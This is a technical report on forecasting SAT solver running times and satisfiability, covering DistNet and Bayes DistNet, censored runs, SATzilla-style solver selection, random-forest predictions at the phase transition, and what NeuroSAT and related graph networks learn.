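The log likelihood combines calibration and sharpness in one number, so it doesn't show, for example, how often the true running time falls within a range that should contain it in 90% of cases.

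### Learning the whole runtime distribution

Earlier methods for predicting runtime distributions first fitted a curve to the runtimes on each training formula, which required many runs per formula. They then trained a regression to predict the curve's parameters from the formula's features. The regression penalised errors in the parameters, although a small error in one parameter may matter far more than a large error in another.

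Eggensperger, Lindauer and Hutter (2017) combined the two stages in *Neural Networks for Predicting Algorithm Runtime Distributions*. Their network, DistNet, takes the features of a formula and outputs the parameters of a chosen family of distributions. Training maximises the likelihood of the individual running times, which removes the need for separate curve fitting. The network is small, with two hidden layers of 16 units each.

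They ran five solvers on seven sets of problems, with 100 random seeds per problem. Of the four families of distributions they tried, the log-normal, in which the logarithm of the running time follows a bell curve, fitted best or tied for best on every set. A statistical test at the 1% level rejected the log-normal for at most 15.2% of the problems in any set.

The table shows the average log likelihoods of log-normal curves on problems not used in training. The "fitted" column uses curves fitted to the 100 runs on the test problem itself. The "best forest" column shows the better of two random-forest methods.

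| Problems | Solver | Fitted | Best forest | DistNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring as SAT | Clasp | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Random 3-SAT | SAPS | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Latin squares | SPEAR | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Latin squares | YalSAT | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Graph colouring | SPEAR | 0.93 | −0.26 | 0.47 |
| Graph colouring | YalSAT | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Route planning | LPG | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

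A difference of 0.73, as for SPEAR on graph colouring, means that DistNet typically gave about twice the probability density to the running times that occurred. The gap between DistNet and the fitted curves measures what DistNet loses by not having run the solver on the new problem. This gap was 0.36 for SAPS but only 0.03 for YalSAT on Latin squares, where the features are enough to predict nearly everything about the distribution, but not which seeds will give short runs.

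DistNet also needed fewer runs. On the Latin squares with YalSAT, it beat a forest trained on 100 runs per problem using only 16. Collecting 16 instead of 100 would save almost 2,000 hours of processor time.

However, Eggensperger and colleagues kept only the problems that the solver always finished within the time limit. This excluded the hardest problems, where a forecast would be most useful.

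### Runs that hit the time limit

A run stopped at the time limit gives only a lower bound on the running time, which statisticians call a censored observation. Medical trials also produce censored observations, because some patients are still alive when the study ends.

The likelihood can account for runs stopped at a time limit c. Let f(t) be the model's density at running time t, and S(t) its probability that a run takes longer than t. A run that finishes at time t contributes f(t) to the likelihood, and a run stopped at c contributes S(c).

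Suppose a researcher runs a solver with ten seeds and a limit of 100 seconds. Four runs finish, after 10, 30, 60 and 80 seconds, and the other six hit the limit. If the runtime distribution is exponential with mean β, then f(t) = (1/β)e^(−t/β) and S(c) = e^(−c/β). The ten runs last 180 + 600 = 780 seconds in total, so the likelihood is

(1/β)⁴ × e^(−780/β)

It is largest when β = 780/4 = 195 seconds. Counting the six stopped runs as finished at 100 seconds would give a mean of 78 seconds, and leaving them out would give 45. Both mistakes make the solver look much faster than it is.

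The same bias affects regression models. Hutter and colleagues imposed artificially low time limits on runs whose true times they knew, and trained random forests on the results. With one fixed limit for all runs, leaving out the stopped runs led to consistent underestimates. Counting them as finished at the limit gave good forecasts up to the limit but not beyond it.

They also tried an iterative method that fits a forest to the finished runs, uses the forecasts to fill in a plausible time above the limit for each stopped run, refits the forest, and repeats. This gave unbiased forecasts up to about twice the limit, which is not very far when running times span several orders of magnitude. The variances were also often too small, because the filled-in times all lay close to the limit. Results were much better when the limit varied from problem to problem. The iterative method then had the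 lowest errors, and its variances were competitive.

Tuero and Buro (2021) used the likelihood for stopped runs in *Bayes DistNet*, a modification of DistNet that learns a probability distribution for each weight to represent uncertainty about its value. Standard training picks a single value for each weight, even if many values fit the data about equally well. To make a forecast, Bayes DistNet draws 16 sets of weights, obtains one running time from each, and fits a curve to the 16 results.

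Tuero and Buro tested both networks on the factoring and route-planning data. With only one run per training problem, Bayes DistNet's log likelihood on the factoring problems was −0.46, compared with −0.74 for DistNet, each using the better of two distribution families for that network. With four runs per problem the scores were 0.05 and −0.22, and with enough runs the two networks did equally well. Tuero and Buro also took eight runs per problem and imposed increasingly strict time limits, training both networks with a likelihood that accounts for stopped runs. As more runs hit the limit, Bayes DistNet's performance declined more slowly than DistNet's. Its forecasts also became wider on artificially altered features far from the training data, whereas DistNet's stayed narrow.

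All of the spread in a Bayes DistNet forecast comes from the network's random weights. A wide forecast may therefore mean that the running time depends heavily on the solver's random seed, or that the network was trained on too few similar problems. More training data would help only in the second case.

### Choosing a solver for each formula

Likelihoods measure the quality of a forecast, but a user may care more about the time it saves. No SAT solver is best on every formula, and their running times often differ greatly. *Understanding the Empirical Hardness of NP-Complete Problems* (Leyton-Brown, Hoos and colleagues, 2014) describes SATzilla, which therefore chooses a solver for each formula. The original version computes the formula's features, forecasts the running time of several solvers, and runs the one with the shortest forecast. Later versions first run other solvers for a short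 fixed time, which may solve an easy formula before any selection is needed.

SATzilla placed second and third in several categories of the 2003 SAT Competition. It won five medals in 2007 and five more in 2009. In the 2012 SAT Challenge it came first in three of the four categories it could enter and second in the fourth.

Medals depend on the quality of the available solvers as well as on the choice between them. One can isolate the effect of the choice by comparing a selector with the single solver that does best overall and with a perfect selector that always picks the fastest solver. Suppose solver A takes 10, 1,000 and 50 seconds on three formulas, and solver B takes 500, 20 and 60. The best single solver is B, with a total of 580 seconds, while a perfect selector would need 80. A selector that errs only on the third formula needs 90 seconds, so it closes 98% of the gap between B and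 the perfect selector. The error adds only 10 seconds because the two solvers take similar times on that formula.

A 2015 contest scored selection systems in this way on satisfiability and other hard problems. A score of 0 meant perfect selection, and 1 meant no better than the best single solver. A successor of SATzilla won with 0.366, so it closed about 63% of the gap between the two. Even the last of the eleven ranked systems closed slightly more than half.

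By the time of its 2012 successes, SATzilla had replaced running-time prediction with a classifier that picks a solver directly, trained with larger penalties for mistakes that waste more time. These later results therefore cannot show whether running-time forecasts are calibrated.

Even when a selector does use forecasts, only their order matters, so it would make the same choices if every forecast were ten times too low. Picking the shortest forecast doesn't require standard deviations, so the overconfident Gaussian process for Concorde could still be useful for selection.

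An early study of randomised solvers by Hutter and colleagues shows that inaccurate forecasts can still be useful. For each formula, they predicted how long the local-search solver Novelty+ would take with each of six settings of its noise parameter, which controls how randomly it searches, and chose the setting with the shortest predicted time. On a mixture of random formulas and Latin squares, the forecasts had an RMSE of 0.77, a factor of about six, yet the chosen settings made the solver 9.5 times as fast, on average, as the best fixed setting. On the random formulas or the Latin squares alone, the chosen settings were slightly slower than the best fixed setting (0.88 and 0.94 times its speed, respectively). Choosing a setting for each formula helps when the best setting varies between formulas, and within each of these sets it varied little.

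### Decisions that need the probabilities

Restarting is a decision for which the order of the forecasts is not enough. If a run seems unlucky, one can stop it and start again with a new seed. Let T be the running time for a random seed. If every run gets at most c seconds, the expected total time until one succeeds is

E[min(T, c)] / P(T ≤ c)

where the numerator is the average time spent per attempt and the denominator is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose half of the seeds finish in 1 second and the other half take 1,000. Without restarts, the expected time is about 500 seconds. Restarting after each second reduces it to 1/0.5 = 2 seconds. But if the runtime distribution is exponential, the formula gives the same answer for every c, so restarting gains nothing.

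A forecast of the whole distribution can distinguish between these cases, which a forecast of the average time can't. Tuero and Buro, like Eggensperger and colleagues, give restarts as a reason to predict runtime distributions. Both groups scored only the forecasts, not the time that restarts based on them would save.

The benefit depends on the probabilities being roughly right. If the forecast gives a 50% chance of finishing within a second but only 1% of seeds do, restarting every second takes 100 seconds on average instead of 2. If no seed finishes within a second, the solver restarts forever.

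## Can a formula's satisfiability be guessed without solving it?

At the satisfiability threshold, half of all random 3-SAT formulas are satisfiable, so always giving the same answer is right half the time. The only way to be certain is to run a complete solver, which quickly becomes slow as formulas grow. In *Predicting Satisfiability at the Phase Transition*, Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2012) timed the solver kcnfs07 on such formulas. Beyond 200 variables, its median running time grew about 2.3-fold with every 25 variables added, which compounds to roughly 600,000-fold between 200 and 600 variables.

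The solvers people use show this exponential growth, but other algorithms might avoid it. The exponential time hypothesis, proposed in 1999, was that every algorithm needs exponential time on the hardest 3-SAT formulas. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their AI models had refuted it. But Voss (2026) reports in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* that Anthropic's algorithm is faster than trying every assignment only on formulas with more than 10^10000 variables. The result therefore makes no difference to any formula in this section.

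Guessing whether a formula is satisfiable is much easier than solving it. Simple statistics of a threshold formula predict satisfiability correctly about 70% of the time, and neural networks have exceeded 80%.

### Estimating the probability by calculation

One could try to calculate the probability from the expected number of satisfying assignments, 2^n × (7/8)^m. A threshold formula with 100 variables has about 428 clauses, so the expected number is about 190,000. If each of the 2^100 assignments succeeded or failed independently of the others, the probability that none of them works would be

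(1 − (7/8)^m)^(2^n) ≈ e^(−190,000)

This estimate implies that every such formula is almost certainly satisfiable, but half of them are not. For 600 variables, the expected number of solutions is about 10^32, so the estimate implies even greater certainty but is wrong just as often.

The mistake is the independence assumption. Two assignments that differ in one variable agree on every clause that doesn't contain it. Suppose an assignment satisfies the formula and one variable is flipped. The variable appears in about 13 clauses on average, and the flip breaks a clause only if that variable supplied its only true literal. This is one of the seven ways three literals can satisfy a clause, so each clause breaks with probability 1/7. The chance that none breaks is about 16%, allowing for the varying number of clauses per variable. An assignment chosen at random has only about a 1 in 10^25 chance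 of satisfying all 428 clauses. Satisfying assignments therefore cluster, so a few formulas have an enormous number of them and many have none.

A better estimate must also distinguish between formulas of the same size, which the calculation above can't do. One easily computed clue is how often each variable appears with and without negation. If a variable appears 11 times as "x" and once as "not x", making it true satisfies 11 clauses and makes a literal false in only one. If it appears six times each way, either choice makes six literals false. In a typical threshold formula, giving every variable its more frequent sign makes about 61% of the literals true, compared with 50% for a random assignment. The share of clauses that fail drops from 12.5% to about 0.39³, or 6%. A formula with more lopsided variables leaves fewer clauses to repair, so it should be more likely to be satisfiable.

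Calculating how much more likely would require further assumptions about how assignments depend on each other. The alternative is to solve many formulas and count how often those with a given imbalance are satisfiable. *Predicting Propositional Satisfiability via End-to-End Learning* (Cameron, Chen and colleagues, 2020) credits a 1996 paper by Sandholm and the 2012 study with showing that hand-designed features can predict satisfiability better than random guessing.

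### Accuracy from 100 to 600 variables

The 2012 study grew out of the hierarchical model of running times, whose classifier had predicted satisfiability correctly for 86% of threshold formulas with 400 variables. Xu and colleagues had two doubts about this result. Some of the classifier's features came from short runs of a solver, which can solve a small formula outright, and in that case the classifier only repeats an answer the solver has already found. They had also tested only one size of threshold formula, and accuracy might fall to 50% on larger formulas, where a guess would be more useful.

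They therefore generated 1,000 threshold formulas at each of 21 sizes, from 100 to 600 variables in steps of 25. To place them at the threshold, they used an empirical formula for the number of clauses,

c = 4.258v + 58.26v^(−2/3)

where v is the number of variables. The second term matters only for small formulas. In most of the collections, between 49% and 51% of the formulas were satisfiable.

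The classifier used 61 hand-designed features of the kinds used to predict running times, but none that required running a solver. For a formula with 550 variables, computing these features took 41 seconds, almost all of it for the six linear-programming features. The classifier was a forest of 99 decision trees, which predicted "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable" by majority vote. Xu and colleagues trained a separate forest for each formula size on 60% of the formulas and tested it on the other 40%. They repeated this with 25 random splits and took the median accuracy.

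Accuracy ranged from 68.2%, at 200 variables, to 76.2%, at 575, and the two kinds of error were about equally common. Average accuracy was 70.9% over the ten sizes from 100 to 325 variables and 73.4% over the ten from 375 to 600. Removing the solver runs had therefore lowered accuracy considerably, from 86% to 72.4% at 400 variables, but accuracy did not decline as the formulas grew.

Xu and colleagues also used a significance test to compare accuracy at every pair of formula sizes. Accuracy was significantly higher on the larger formulas in 133 of the 210 pairs, and on the smaller ones in 21. There is no sign that accuracy declines with size, but these numbers probably exaggerate the evidence that it increases. The 25 splits at each size reuse the same 1,000 formulas, so a collection that happens to be easy to predict will look easy in nearly every split.

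The results for the two largest sizes are less certain, because kcnfs07 failed to solve two of the 575-variable formulas and 117 of the 600-variable ones within ten hours each. Xu and colleagues ran a local-search solver on each of these five more times, again for up to ten hours, and it found no satisfying assignment. Since that limit was more than 100 times the solver's longest run on any 600-variable formula it solved, they counted all 119 as unsatisfiable. This is probably right but not proven, and they invite sceptical readers to ignore the two largest sizes. At 550 variables, where every answer is certain, the accuracy was 74.7%.

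A second experiment tested whether the same patterns hold at every size. Xu and colleagues trained a forest on 25,000 additional formulas with 100 variables, which solvers can solve almost instantly, and applied it to all the other sizes. It predicted satisfiability about as well as the forests trained on each size, and in many cases better.

This transfer depended on rescaling each feature to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 among formulas of the same size before applying the forest to a new size. The raw features vary less in larger formulas, so a cutoff learned at one size would not have worked at another. The rescaling doesn't reveal any answers, because anyone can generate random formulas and compute their features without solving them. But the forest can't classify a single large formula in isolation, because rescaling its features requires other formulas from the same distribution.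 An industrial formula of unknown origin may have no such comparison group.

### A rule with two questions

Most of the 61 features were unnecessary. Xu and colleagues tried every set of one, two or three features, and the same pair was best for both small and large formulas. On the larger formulas, the best single feature gave 64.6% accuracy, that pair 69.6%, and ten features 72.8%.

The first feature of the pair comes from the linear-programming relaxation, which requires the sum x + (1 − y) + z to be at least 1 for a clause such as "x or not y or z". The linear program maximises the total of these sums while meeting this condition for every clause. Maximising the total pushes each variable towards the sign that occurs more often, but the conditions hold some variables at fractional values, because rounding them would leave a clause without a true literal. The feature is the standard deviation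 of the variables' distances to the nearest whole number, divided by the mean of those distances.

The feature equals 3 if one variable in ten has the value ½ and the rest are whole numbers, 1 if half of them have the value ½, and 0 if all of them do. A high value thus suggests that the program has settled most of the variables and that the conflicts involve only a few.

The second feature is the average imbalance between positive and negative literals,

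(2/n) × Σ_i |½ − P_i / (P_i + N_i)|

where P_i and N_i are the numbers of times variable i appears without and with negation. A variable that appears six times each way contributes 0 to the average, one that appears nine times one way and three times the other contributes 0.5, and one that always has the same sign contributes 1.

Xu and colleagues built a single decision tree with three leaves, using only these two features and the 25,000 formulas with 100 variables. The tree predicts "satisfiable" if the linear-programming feature is above its average for formulas of that size. Otherwise, the prediction depends on whether the imbalance is more than 0.165 standard deviations above its average.

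| Linear-programming feature | Literal signs | Prediction | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above average | Not used | Satisfiable | 60–70% |
| Below average | Unbalanced | Satisfiable | About 50% |
| Below average | Fairly balanced | Unsatisfiable | 70–80% |

The tree's overall accuracy exceeded 65% at every size up to 600 variables. It does no better than chance on formulas in the middle row, so all of its advantage over guessing comes from the other two leaves.

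The five-clause formula from the beginning of this report shows how the rule works, although it is far too small to be a fair test and its clauses have only two literals:

(a or b), (not a or c), (not b or c), (not c or d), (not c or not d)

The relaxed conditions have exactly one solution, with all four variables at ½, so the first feature is 0. Each of a, b and d appears once with each sign, and c appears twice with each sign, so the imbalance is also 0. With both features at their lowest possible values, the tree would predict "unsatisfiable", which is correct.

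### When the forest is confident

The share of the 99 trees that vote "satisfiable" can measure the full forest's confidence. The forest was almost always right when this share was close to 0 or 1, but its accuracy fell towards 50% when the share was close to one half. Low-confidence predictions outnumbered high-confidence ones, though by a slightly smaller margin on larger formulas.

This makes the forest more useful than its average accuracy suggests. A forecaster that is right 73% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 73% has a Brier score of 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.197, compared with 0.25 for a constant 50%. A calibrated forecaster with the same accuracy but varying confidence does better. Suppose it gives 96% to its answer on half of the formulas and 50% on the rest. It is still right 73% of the time, but its Brier score is

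½ × (0.96 × 0.04) + ½ × 0.25 ≈ 0.144

Xu and colleagues published histograms of the forest's right and wrong predictions at each level of confidence, but no Brier scores or calibration errors. The histograms show that accuracy rose with confidence. They don't establish that formulas with 80% of the votes for "satisfiable" are satisfiable 80% of the time. Vote shares are not fitted to match frequencies, so they could be systematically too extreme or too cautious and still rank the formulas well.

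The solver kcnfs07 also tended to be faster on formulas where the forest was confident, with vote shares close to 0 or 1. This held for both sizes that Xu and colleagues plotted, 200 and 500 variables. The forest is therefore most reliable on formulas that a solver would finish soonest, and close to guessing on many of those where a good forecast would save the most time.

### Networks trained on raw formulas

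As with running times, a neural network can predict satisfiability from the formula itself, without hand-designed features. In *Graph Neural Networks and Boolean Satisfiability*, Bünz and Lamm (2017) trained such a network on random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable. It reached about 70% accuracy at the ratio of clauses to variables nearest the threshold.

Cameron and colleagues tested this approach on formulas as large as those used in 2012. They generated 10,000 threshold formulas at each of 11 sizes from 100 to 600 variables, exactly half of them satisfiable. At each size, they used 8,000 formulas for training, 1,000 to choose the best version of each model and 1,000 for testing.

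Their main network takes a table with a row for each clause and a column for each variable. Each entry records whether the variable appears in the clause, and if so with which sign. The network then applies eight layers of calculation. In each layer, it updates the numbers attached to every non-empty entry using four things:

- the entry's current numbers
- the average over the other clauses that contain the same variable
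- the average over the variables in the same clause
- the average over the whole table

Each layer spreads information further through the formula, from a clause to its variables, then to the other clauses that contain them. Finally, the network averages all the entries into a list of 64 numbers and converts these into a probability that the formula is satisfiable.

Because averages don't depend on order, shuffling the clauses or renumbering the variables can't change the result. These changes don't affect satisfiability either, and a network whose output depended on order would have to learn this from examples. Cameron and colleagues tried a convolutional network, which treats the table as an image, and its accuracy never exceeded 50.5%. A method that copies the answer of the most similar training formula also ignores order, but its accuracy never exceeded 53%, so ignoring order was not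 enough by itself.

They compared this "exchangeable" network with the message-passing network NeuroSAT and a forest that used the 61 features. Both networks did slightly better when they were also trained to predict a satisfying assignment, and the table shows those versions. For each row, they trained the models on formulas of the size shown.

| Variables | Forest (2012 study) | Forest (2020 study) | Exchangeable network | Message-passing network |
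|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69.4% | 70.2% | 72.6% | 75.1% |
| 200 | 68.2% | 73.4% | 77.2% | 78.1% |
| 300 | 71.4% | 74.4% | 80.0% | 78.8% |
| 400 | 72.4% | 71.1% | 79.0% | 78.1% |
| 500 | 73.7% | 77.3% | 80.9% | 79.5% |
| 600 | 73.2% | 81.3% | 83.7% | 81.8% |

Averaged over all 11 sizes, both networks were right about 79% of the time and the forest about 73%. With 11,000 test formulas, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

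The network's 84% accuracy at 600 variables, the study's best-known figure, was only 2.4 percentage points better than the forest's 81% on the same formulas. With 1,000 test formulas, each accuracy has a standard error of slightly more than one point. The forest's result is surprising because it is eight points above the figure from 2012. The larger training set (8,000 formulas instead of 600) doesn't seem to explain this, because the newer forest was only about one point better on average from 100 to 450 variables. The 600-variable formulas in the 2020 collection may have been easier to predict.

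Once trained, the exchangeable network makes a prediction in time proportional to the length of the formula. At 600 variables, it was more than 100 times as fast as computing the hand-designed features. Training took at least 40 hours.

Cameron and colleagues also trained each model only on formulas with 100 variables, which a solver finishes in about 10 milliseconds, and tested it on the larger ones.

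| Variables in test formulas | Forest | Exchangeable network | Message-passing network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 69.5% | 75.9% | 70.4% |
| 300 | 71.1% | 78.0% | 72.9% |
| 400 | 68.1% | 75.6% | 71.1% |
| 500 | 71.6% | 77.7% | 68.6% |
| 600 | 73.9% | 80.9% | 68.3% |

When tested on formulas of a different size from those it was trained on, the exchangeable network was at most a few percentage points less accurate than when trained on that size. It was more accurate on formulas with 600 variables, which take hours to solve, than on new formulas of its training size (80.9% against 72.6%). The message-passing network matched it when trained and tested on the same size, but transferred less well to other sizes, and its accuracy declined on the largest formulas.

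Another experiment bears on whether the network's probabilities make logical sense. Removing a clause can never make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable, because any assignment that satisfied all the clauses still satisfies the rest. A coherent estimate of the probability of satisfiability therefore can't fall when a clause is removed. Cameron and colleagues took a formula that the network judged unsatisfiable and deleted randomly chosen clauses one at a time, repeating this 20 times. They describe a general trend of the predicted probability rising as clauses were removed, which is weaker than the requirement that it never fall.

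### Has anyone done better?

Newer networks have higher accuracy on smaller formulas. *G4SATBench* (Li, Guo and Si, 2023) compared several kinds of network on random 3-SAT formulas at the threshold, training each on 160,000 formulas. The best accuracy was 96% on the "easy" set and 85% on the "medium" set, which has larger formulas. Accuracy therefore fell with size, unlike in the earlier studies. The results may still be consistent, since a network may be able to come close to solving very small formulas but lose that ability as they grow. Networks also did worse on formulas larger than those they were trained on.

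For formulas with 600 variables, the 84% from 2020 still appears to be the best published accuracy.

Predicting whether a formula is satisfiable is much easier for these networks than finding an assignment that satisfies it. On the medium set, a message-passing network predicted satisfiability correctly for 85% of formulas, but a version trained to produce satisfying assignments found them for only 42% of the satisfiable formulas. *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2026) found that networks trained to produce assignments get much worse as formulas get larger, and perform well below classical algorithms.

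Xu and colleagues conjectured that prediction stays above chance at every formula size, and that even their three-leaf tree's accuracy stays above some fixed level greater than 50%. No experiment can establish this for every size. They also proposed a simpler version for theorists to try, with a tree that uses only one of the two tests. Neither version appears to have been proved or refuted.

The answer probably depends on the width of the threshold, which is the number of clauses one must add to lower the share of satisfiable formulas from two thirds to one third. Random formulas of the same size differ slightly in their average imbalance, by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A heuristic argument suggests that such a difference affects satisfiability about as much as adding or removing some multiple of √n clauses. If the width also grows like √n, the imbalance stays informative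 at every size, and the conjecture should hold. If the width grows faster, the effect of the imbalance becomes negligible by comparison, and the accuracy of a rule based on it should fall to 50%.

Wilson's *On the critical exponents of random k-SAT* proves that this number grows at least as fast as √n. The argument uses clauses that contain a variable found nowhere else in the formula. Setting that variable satisfies the clause, so the clause has no effect on whether the formula is satisfiable, and the number of such clauses varies randomly from formula to formula. The OpenAI proof that Gamarnik explains gives an upper bound of n^(5/6) on the growth for 3-SAT, which isn't tight enough to settle the question.

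Earlier experiments that Wilson cites had suggested much slower growth, about n^(1/3), on formulas small enough to solve. If formulas with a few hundred variables follow this rate, differences in imbalance would matter more as the formulas grow, which would fit the slight rise in accuracy that both studies observed. Wilson's bound implies that growth this slow cannot continue indefinitely.

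## What does a neural network trained on satisfiability learn?

A network that correctly predicts satisfiability for 80% of threshold formulas might rely on statistical features, such as the balance of positive and negative literals, or it might search for a satisfying assignment and answer according to whether it finds one. The clearest evidence that a network can learn to search comes from NeuroSAT, the message-passing network in the previous section's comparisons. In *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2019) trained it on formulas for which statistical features are almost useless.

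### How NeuroSAT works

NeuroSAT represents a formula as a graph with one node for each clause and one for each literal (a variable or its negation). An edge joins each clause to the literals in it, and a different kind of edge joins each literal to its negation. Every node has a vector of 128 numbers. All literals start with the same vector, and so do all clauses, so the pattern of edges is the network's only information about the formula.

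Each round of message passing has two steps:

1. For each clause, the network adds up the messages from its literals and uses the sum to update the clause's vector.
2. For each literal, it adds up the messages from the clauses containing it, and uses the sum and the vector of the literal's negation to update the literal's vector.

After one round, the vector for a literal can reflect how many clauses contain it. After further rounds, it can also reflect the other literals in those clauses, the clauses that contain those literals, and so on. The same small neural networks compute the messages and updates for every literal and every clause, so a trained NeuroSAT can run on a formula of any size, for any number of rounds. Renaming the variables, or swapping a variable with its negation throughout the formula, can't change NeuroSAT's answer.

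After the last round, another small network converts each literal's vector into a single number, called its vote. If the average vote is y, the probability that the formula is satisfiable is

1 / (1 + e^(−y))

An average vote of 0 gives a 50% predicted probability that the formula is satisfiable, −0.5 gives 38%, and 5 gives 99.3%. Training pushes this probability towards 100% for satisfiable formulas and towards 0% for the others. The training data label each formula only as satisfiable or unsatisfiable and include no satisfying assignments.

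The training formulas come in pairs. Selsam and colleagues add random clauses one at a time, running a solver after each, until the formula becomes unsatisfiable. They then flip the sign of one literal in the last clause, which always makes the formula satisfiable again. This works because at least one assignment satisfies the earlier clauses, and every such assignment makes all the literals in the last clause false. Flipping one of those literals makes the clause true.

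The two formulas in a pair have the same number of variables and the same clause lengths. With 40 variables, each has almost 200 clauses and about a thousand literals, and the two differ only in the sign of one literal. Flipping that sign changes the average imbalance between positive and negative literals, one of the best predictors in the previous section, by only about 0.002. A rule based on such statistics will nearly always give both formulas the same answer, so it will be right about half the time. Selsam and colleagues also tried a recurrent network, which reads the clauses in sequence, and it did no better than 50% even on the formulas it was trained on.

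### A search for an assignment

Selsam and colleagues trained NeuroSAT on millions of formulas with 10 to 40 variables, using 26 rounds of message passing. It correctly classified 85% of new formulas with 40 variables, including 96% of the unsatisfiable ones and 73% of the satisfiable ones.

The votes explain this difference. For the first several rounds on a satisfiable formula, almost every literal has a slightly negative vote, which means "unsatisfiable" with low confidence. Then a few scattered votes turn positive, and suddenly all of them become strongly positive and hardly change afterward. On formulas that NeuroSAT classifies as unsatisfiable, this switch never happens. The votes stay slightly negative for as long as it runs, so it never becomes highly confident that a formula is unsatisfiable.

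At the switch, the literals' vectors also separate into two clusters, which usually correspond to the true and false literals of a satisfying assignment. Either cluster could hold the true literals, so Selsam and colleagues tried both possibilities. This gave satisfying assignments for 70% of the satisfiable formulas, almost as many as the 73% that the network classified correctly.

Running the network for longer also helps, as one would expect of a search. On satisfiable formulas with 200 variables, five times the largest size in training, NeuroSAT found satisfying assignments for fewer than 10% in 26 rounds and for 25% in four times as many.

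The procedure also works on other kinds of problem. Selsam and colleagues took questions about small graphs, such as whether the nodes can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbours match, and translated them into formulas. NeuroSAT was trained only on random formulas, and the graph formulas had over two and a half times as many clauses on average. After 512 rounds, it had found satisfying assignments for 85% of the 4,888 satisfiable graph formulas. Statistical signs learned from random formulas would be unlikely to work on these. Still, ordinary solvers are far more reliable, and Selsam and colleagues see no obvious way for NeuroSAT to beat them.

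The same architecture can learn something different when trained on different data. In a second experiment, every unsatisfiable formula contained one of three small contradictions, each made of three to nine clauses. The network classified every test formula correctly, and this time it was confident when it answered "unsatisfiable". It seems to have memorised the three contradictions, and Selsam and colleagues do not expect it to recognise others.

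Any training set with built-in contradictions carries the risk that a network will learn only to spot them. Gal, Ascher and Haber (2026), in *Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction*, build in contradictions to avoid the growing amount of computation needed to label formulas with a solver. Each of their unsatisfiable 3-SAT formulas includes all eight possible clauses on some set of three variables. A network could do well on such formulas by learning to spot that one pattern.

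### What a yes and a no are worth

When NeuroSAT predicts that a formula is satisfiable, it usually also yields an assignment, which anyone can check in one pass through the clauses. If the assignment satisfies every clause, the formula is certainly satisfiable, whether or not the network's probabilities are calibrated.

The network's yes is much less reliable when it comes without a working assignment. Out of 100 satisfiable and 100 unsatisfiable formulas with 40 variables, the network answers yes to about 73 of the satisfiable ones and 4 of the unsatisfiable ones. If the 70 formulas with a readable assignment are all among the 73, seven yes answers have no assignment to support them, and four of those seven are wrong.

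A no is evidence only that a search has failed, and its value depends on how often the search succeeds. Suppose half of the formulas are satisfiable, and the network finds an assignment for a share s of those. After a failed search, the probability that the formula is satisfiable is

(1 − s) / (2 − s)

This is 23% if s is 0.7, as for NeuroSAT with 40 variables, and 43% if s is 0.25, as with 200 variables and extra rounds. A failure should therefore lower one's credence a lot for a small formula but only slightly for a large one. NeuroSAT learned its probabilities from formulas with at most 40 variables, so there is no reason to expect them to reflect this difference.

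A classifier that uses a formula's statistics, such as the random forest in the previous section, provides neither a satisfying assignment nor a proof of unsatisfiability to check. If it is calibrated, though, its probabilities can be trusted for both answers. It also doesn't have to solve the formula, so its accuracy won't necessarily fall as formulas grow.

The Brier score allows a comparison. A forecaster that gives probability 1 after a successful search and (1 − s)/(2 − s) after a failed one has an expected score of

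(1 − s) / (2(2 − s))

This is 0.115 for s = 0.7 and 0.214 for s = 0.25. The previous section's statistical forecaster, which is right 73% of the time and always states 73% confidence, scores 0.197. The search has to succeed on about 35% of satisfiable formulas to match it. So search should give better forecasts than statistics for small formulas and worse ones for large formulas, except on collections like NeuroSAT's pairs, where the statistics are uninformative.

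### Classifying formulas and solving them

Many papers on "neural SAT solvers" report only how often a network finds a satisfying assignment, not how often it classifies formulas correctly. The G4SATBench collection of Li and colleagues allows a comparison of the two. Li and colleagues trained NeuroSAT's architecture to classify formulas, both on pairs like those of Selsam and colleagues and on random 3-SAT. *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (Salvatori, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) lists how often the same architecture finds assignments when trained to do so. The last column of the table gives the accuracy, (1 + s)/2, of a forecaster that answers "satisfiable" only when it has found an assignment.

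| Formulas | Variables | Classified correctly | Satisfiable formulas solved | Accuracy from solving alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-literal pairs | 10–40 | 96% | 80% | 90% |
| Random 3-SAT | 10–40 | 96% | 81% | 90% |
| One-literal pairs | 40–200 | 78% | 37% | 69% |
| Random 3-SAT | 40–200 | 85% | 42% | 71% |

Classification was 6 to 14 percentage points more accurate than solving alone would explain. The gap is widest for the larger 3-SAT formulas, where statistical signs are available, so the network probably uses both kinds of evidence there. The comparison isn't exact, because the networks in the two columns were trained differently, and a classifier may find some assignments that the other network misses.

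Li and colleagues also compared how the networks and solvers work. The networks learned something like greedy local search, but not the backtracking that complete solvers use. This fits NeuroSAT's one-sided confidence, because failing to find a solution by local search does not prove that none exists.

High accuracy alone doesn't show that a network searches. Li and colleagues tested NeuroSAT and five other networks on medium-sized formulas that imitate the community structure of industrial problems, and all six were at least 99.4% accurate. Selsam and colleagues point out that it is easy to create collections in which crude statistics perfectly separate satisfiable from unsatisfiable formulas. They designed their pairs to prevent this, and on the larger pairs the same six networks were between 66% and 78% accurate.

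### Neural networks against classical search

RandCSPBench, the collection in *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, tests only whether an algorithm finds an assignment. It omits classification because earlier work on graph colouring produced contradictory results, in which networks classified graphs as colourable with fewer colours than the graphs need.

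The 3-SAT formulas have between 3 and 5 clauses per variable, and the 4-SAT formulas, with four literals per clause, have between 8 and 10. The 4-SAT threshold is about 9.93 clauses per variable. The table shows what share of the satisfiable formulas with up to 256 variables each method solved. It includes the recursive network of Salvatori and colleagues, who used the same test.

| Method | 3-SAT | 4-SAT |
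|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT | 84.5% | 47.5% |
| QuerySAT | 92.4% | 66.6% |
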